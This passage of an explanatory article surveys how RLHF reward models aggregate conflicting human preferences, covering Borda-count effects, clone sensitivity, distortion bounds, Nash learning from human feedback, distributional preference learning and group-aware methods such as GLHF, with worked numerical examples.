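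Shirali and colleagues also analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and found that the Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, while the last, "not at all likely", had the highest average score. A modest change in sampling altered the Borda winner. So the problem can arise with real opinions, but this example doesn't show how often it arises in RLHF, because the respondents weren't comparing chatbot answers and the researchers selected the question.

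Near-copies are a special case of uneven sampling, because five versions of one answer have five times as many chances to appear in a pair. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that even a Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores is sensitive to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can often merge exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to handle.

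If developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, an answer with a higher score can have a lower win rate. Suppose everyone agrees that answers A, B and C deserve scores of 3, 2 and 0, and raters compare B with C nine times as often as A with B, and never compare A with C. B then wins 82% of its comparisons and A only 73%, because A faces a stronger opponent. The Bradley–Terry fit accounts for this and correctly ranks A first. When raters also disagree, the fit still adjusts for opponent strength, but it no longer follows any standard voting rule.

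### When scores depend on features

Real reward models can't assign arbitrary scores to answers, because they compute scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It examines whether Bradley–Terry fitting meets Arrow's Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. The latter requires that if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the scores give that ranking.

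They proved that it violates both, even if raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda count meets the Pareto condition, so the restriction to features causes the Pareto violation.

The structure of the proof is easier to follow in an example where the features are length and accuracy. Answer A is 2 units longer and 1 unit more accurate than answer C, and answer B is 1 unit longer and 1 unit more accurate than C. Suppose 60% of raters care a lot about accuracy and slightly prefer long answers, so they rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% only want brevity and rank them C, B, A. The best-fitting weights are 0.27 for length and zero for accuracy.

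Now the developers add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of A and B are slightly shorter than the originals. The copy of C is slightly shorter and a tiny bit more accurate, and every rater prefers it to C, 60% for its accuracy and 40% for its brevity. If these differences are small enough, the model's weights barely change. The model therefore scores the copy of C lower than C because it is shorter, even though every rater prefers it.

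The reward model contradicts the unanimous preference because the copy differs so little from C. Weights that matched this preference would fit the comparisons between A, B and C less well.

It is less clear how much this matters for large reward models. Their last step is often a weighted sum of features, but training also changes those features, whereas Ge and colleagues hold them fixed. A network that learned a separate feature for accurate short answers could avoid the error in the example.

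Keeping only majority verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every weighted-sum rule based on majority verdicts alone sometimes violates the Pareto condition. They propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which meets both conditions and two others. Their guarantees are for full rankings and RLHF datasets mostly contain pairs, but they don't consider this a fundamental obstacle.

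### How far from the best average?

Axioms show that a rule can go wrong but not how much people lose when it does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures that loss. It assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(k × (u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how reliably people pick what they like more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

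Some distortion is unavoidable. If someone picks her least favourite answer over her favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. Suppose 19% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the other 81% give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time. The second group's preference is so weak that it still picks A 39% of the time. Overall, A and every other answer each win about half of their comparisons.

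A's average utility is 0.19 and everyone else's favourites average 0.08, but a method that receives one comparison per user sees only even contests and can't tell which answer is A. Gölz and colleagues turn this idea into a lower limit on the distortion of any such method with many answers:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 4.6 the limit is about 2.3. Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 at k = 4.6, and for large k it is at least roughly twice the limit. If the policy is restricted in how far it can move from the reference policy, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k.

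The exponential result depends on the raters mostly judging answers that the policy can hardly ever give. Suppose 4% of users give B a utility of 1 and the other answers 0, while 96% give C a utility of 1, A 0.2 and B 0. A beats B in 69% of direct comparisons, and its average utility is almost five times B's. But B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C only 4.4% of the time, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy that almost never gives C, it has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B.

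For this to happen with these numbers, C must make up about 97% of the draws. That is far from normal practice, in which the answers come from a model similar to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues say the distortion of RLHF is still an open question when the two distributions match. The exponential bound is a good reason not to train on comparisons from models very different from the reference policy, but it doesn't predict the distortion in a typical chatbot.

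They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Its top model could in theory give users much less average utility than a lower-ranked one. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so users don't see all pairs equally, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, instead of giving each answer a score. In the A-B-C example without a penalty, that policy always gives A. In Condorcet's circle of three raters, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

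Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, however developers sample the pairs. Their argument replaces the curved logistic function with straight lines. At k = 4.6, the amount by which policy x's win rate against policy y exceeds 50% is never more than

1.15 × (average utility of x) − 0.49 × (average utility of y)

Let x be the Nash policy and y the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so this expression can't be negative, and x's average utility must be at least 0.49 / 1.15, or 43%, of y's.

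Munos and colleagues, who proposed the method, used it to train a language model to summarize text. Developers typically search for the Nash policy by having a model compete with versions of itself. They need a way to predict the winner of each new pair of answers, because a fixed score for each answer isn't enough. The method has no special protection for minorities, and in the A-B-C example it always gives 40% of people their least favourite answer.

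### A spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version of distributional preference learning, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

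This can describe the A-B-C raters much better than Bradley–Terry does. If A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, B has a mean of 0, C has a slightly lower mean, and B and C hardly vary, the model matches all three win rates almost exactly. A has the highest mean, and its wide spread shows that people disagree about it. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike can rank answers by the score each exceeds 99% of the time, which puts B first.

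Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on reward models built from language models. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but they didn't give the reward models that information. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. In the table, "cautious" means ranking answers by that low score instead of the mean.

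| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores made the results worse unless the researchers also used the spread cautiously. The best version then nearly halved the errors but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. A model trained only on harmlessness had an even lower error rate, 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. These results are promising for detecting conflicts between two instructions, although the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores. The method also can't identify who holds which view.

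### Knowing who the raters are

If developers know each rater's type, they can recover the average score across types. Shirali and colleagues show how to do this with DPO when one rater of every type judges each pair, by keeping only the pairs on which all the raters agree. If raters follow Bradley–Terry, the odds that they all pick x rather than all pick y are the product of their individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of their score differences. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average difference.

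In the example with three types of reader, all three prefer the long summary to the medium one 6.9% of the time, and all three prefer the medium one 2.5% of the time. The ratio is e^1, which correctly implies that the long summary's average score is 1/3 higher. But the three agree only 9% of the time, so the developers pay for about 32 judgements for each unanimous set they can use. Shirali and colleagues prove that no DPO-style loss can both reliably find the right policy and use the data where raters disagree. They also describe an approximation that needs only two judgements from the same rater.

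Training a separate reward model for each type of rater uses all the data, but Shirali and colleagues warn that training and storing the models is expensive. Developers still need a rule for combining the models. Some researchers recommend choosing the policy that is best for the worst-off group. But comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but can change which group looks worst off.

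*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing each group's results with the best single policy for that group. Its algorithm, GLHF, trains one policy that takes the user's group memberships into account. In the A-B-C example, that policy could give the majority A and the minority B if the groups are known in advance.

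Groups may overlap, so a user might count as both a teacher and a beginner. Ten such groups give up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. GLHF needs only one comparison per user, and its data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the utility of its best single policy instead of 78%. A second test used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings. Both tests involve choosing from a short fixed list, which is much easier than training a chatbot to write.

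The guarantee also depends on choosing useful groups. GLHF's distortion for a group approaches 1 if the group's members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. When group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, GLHF's worst case is no better than Nash learning's.
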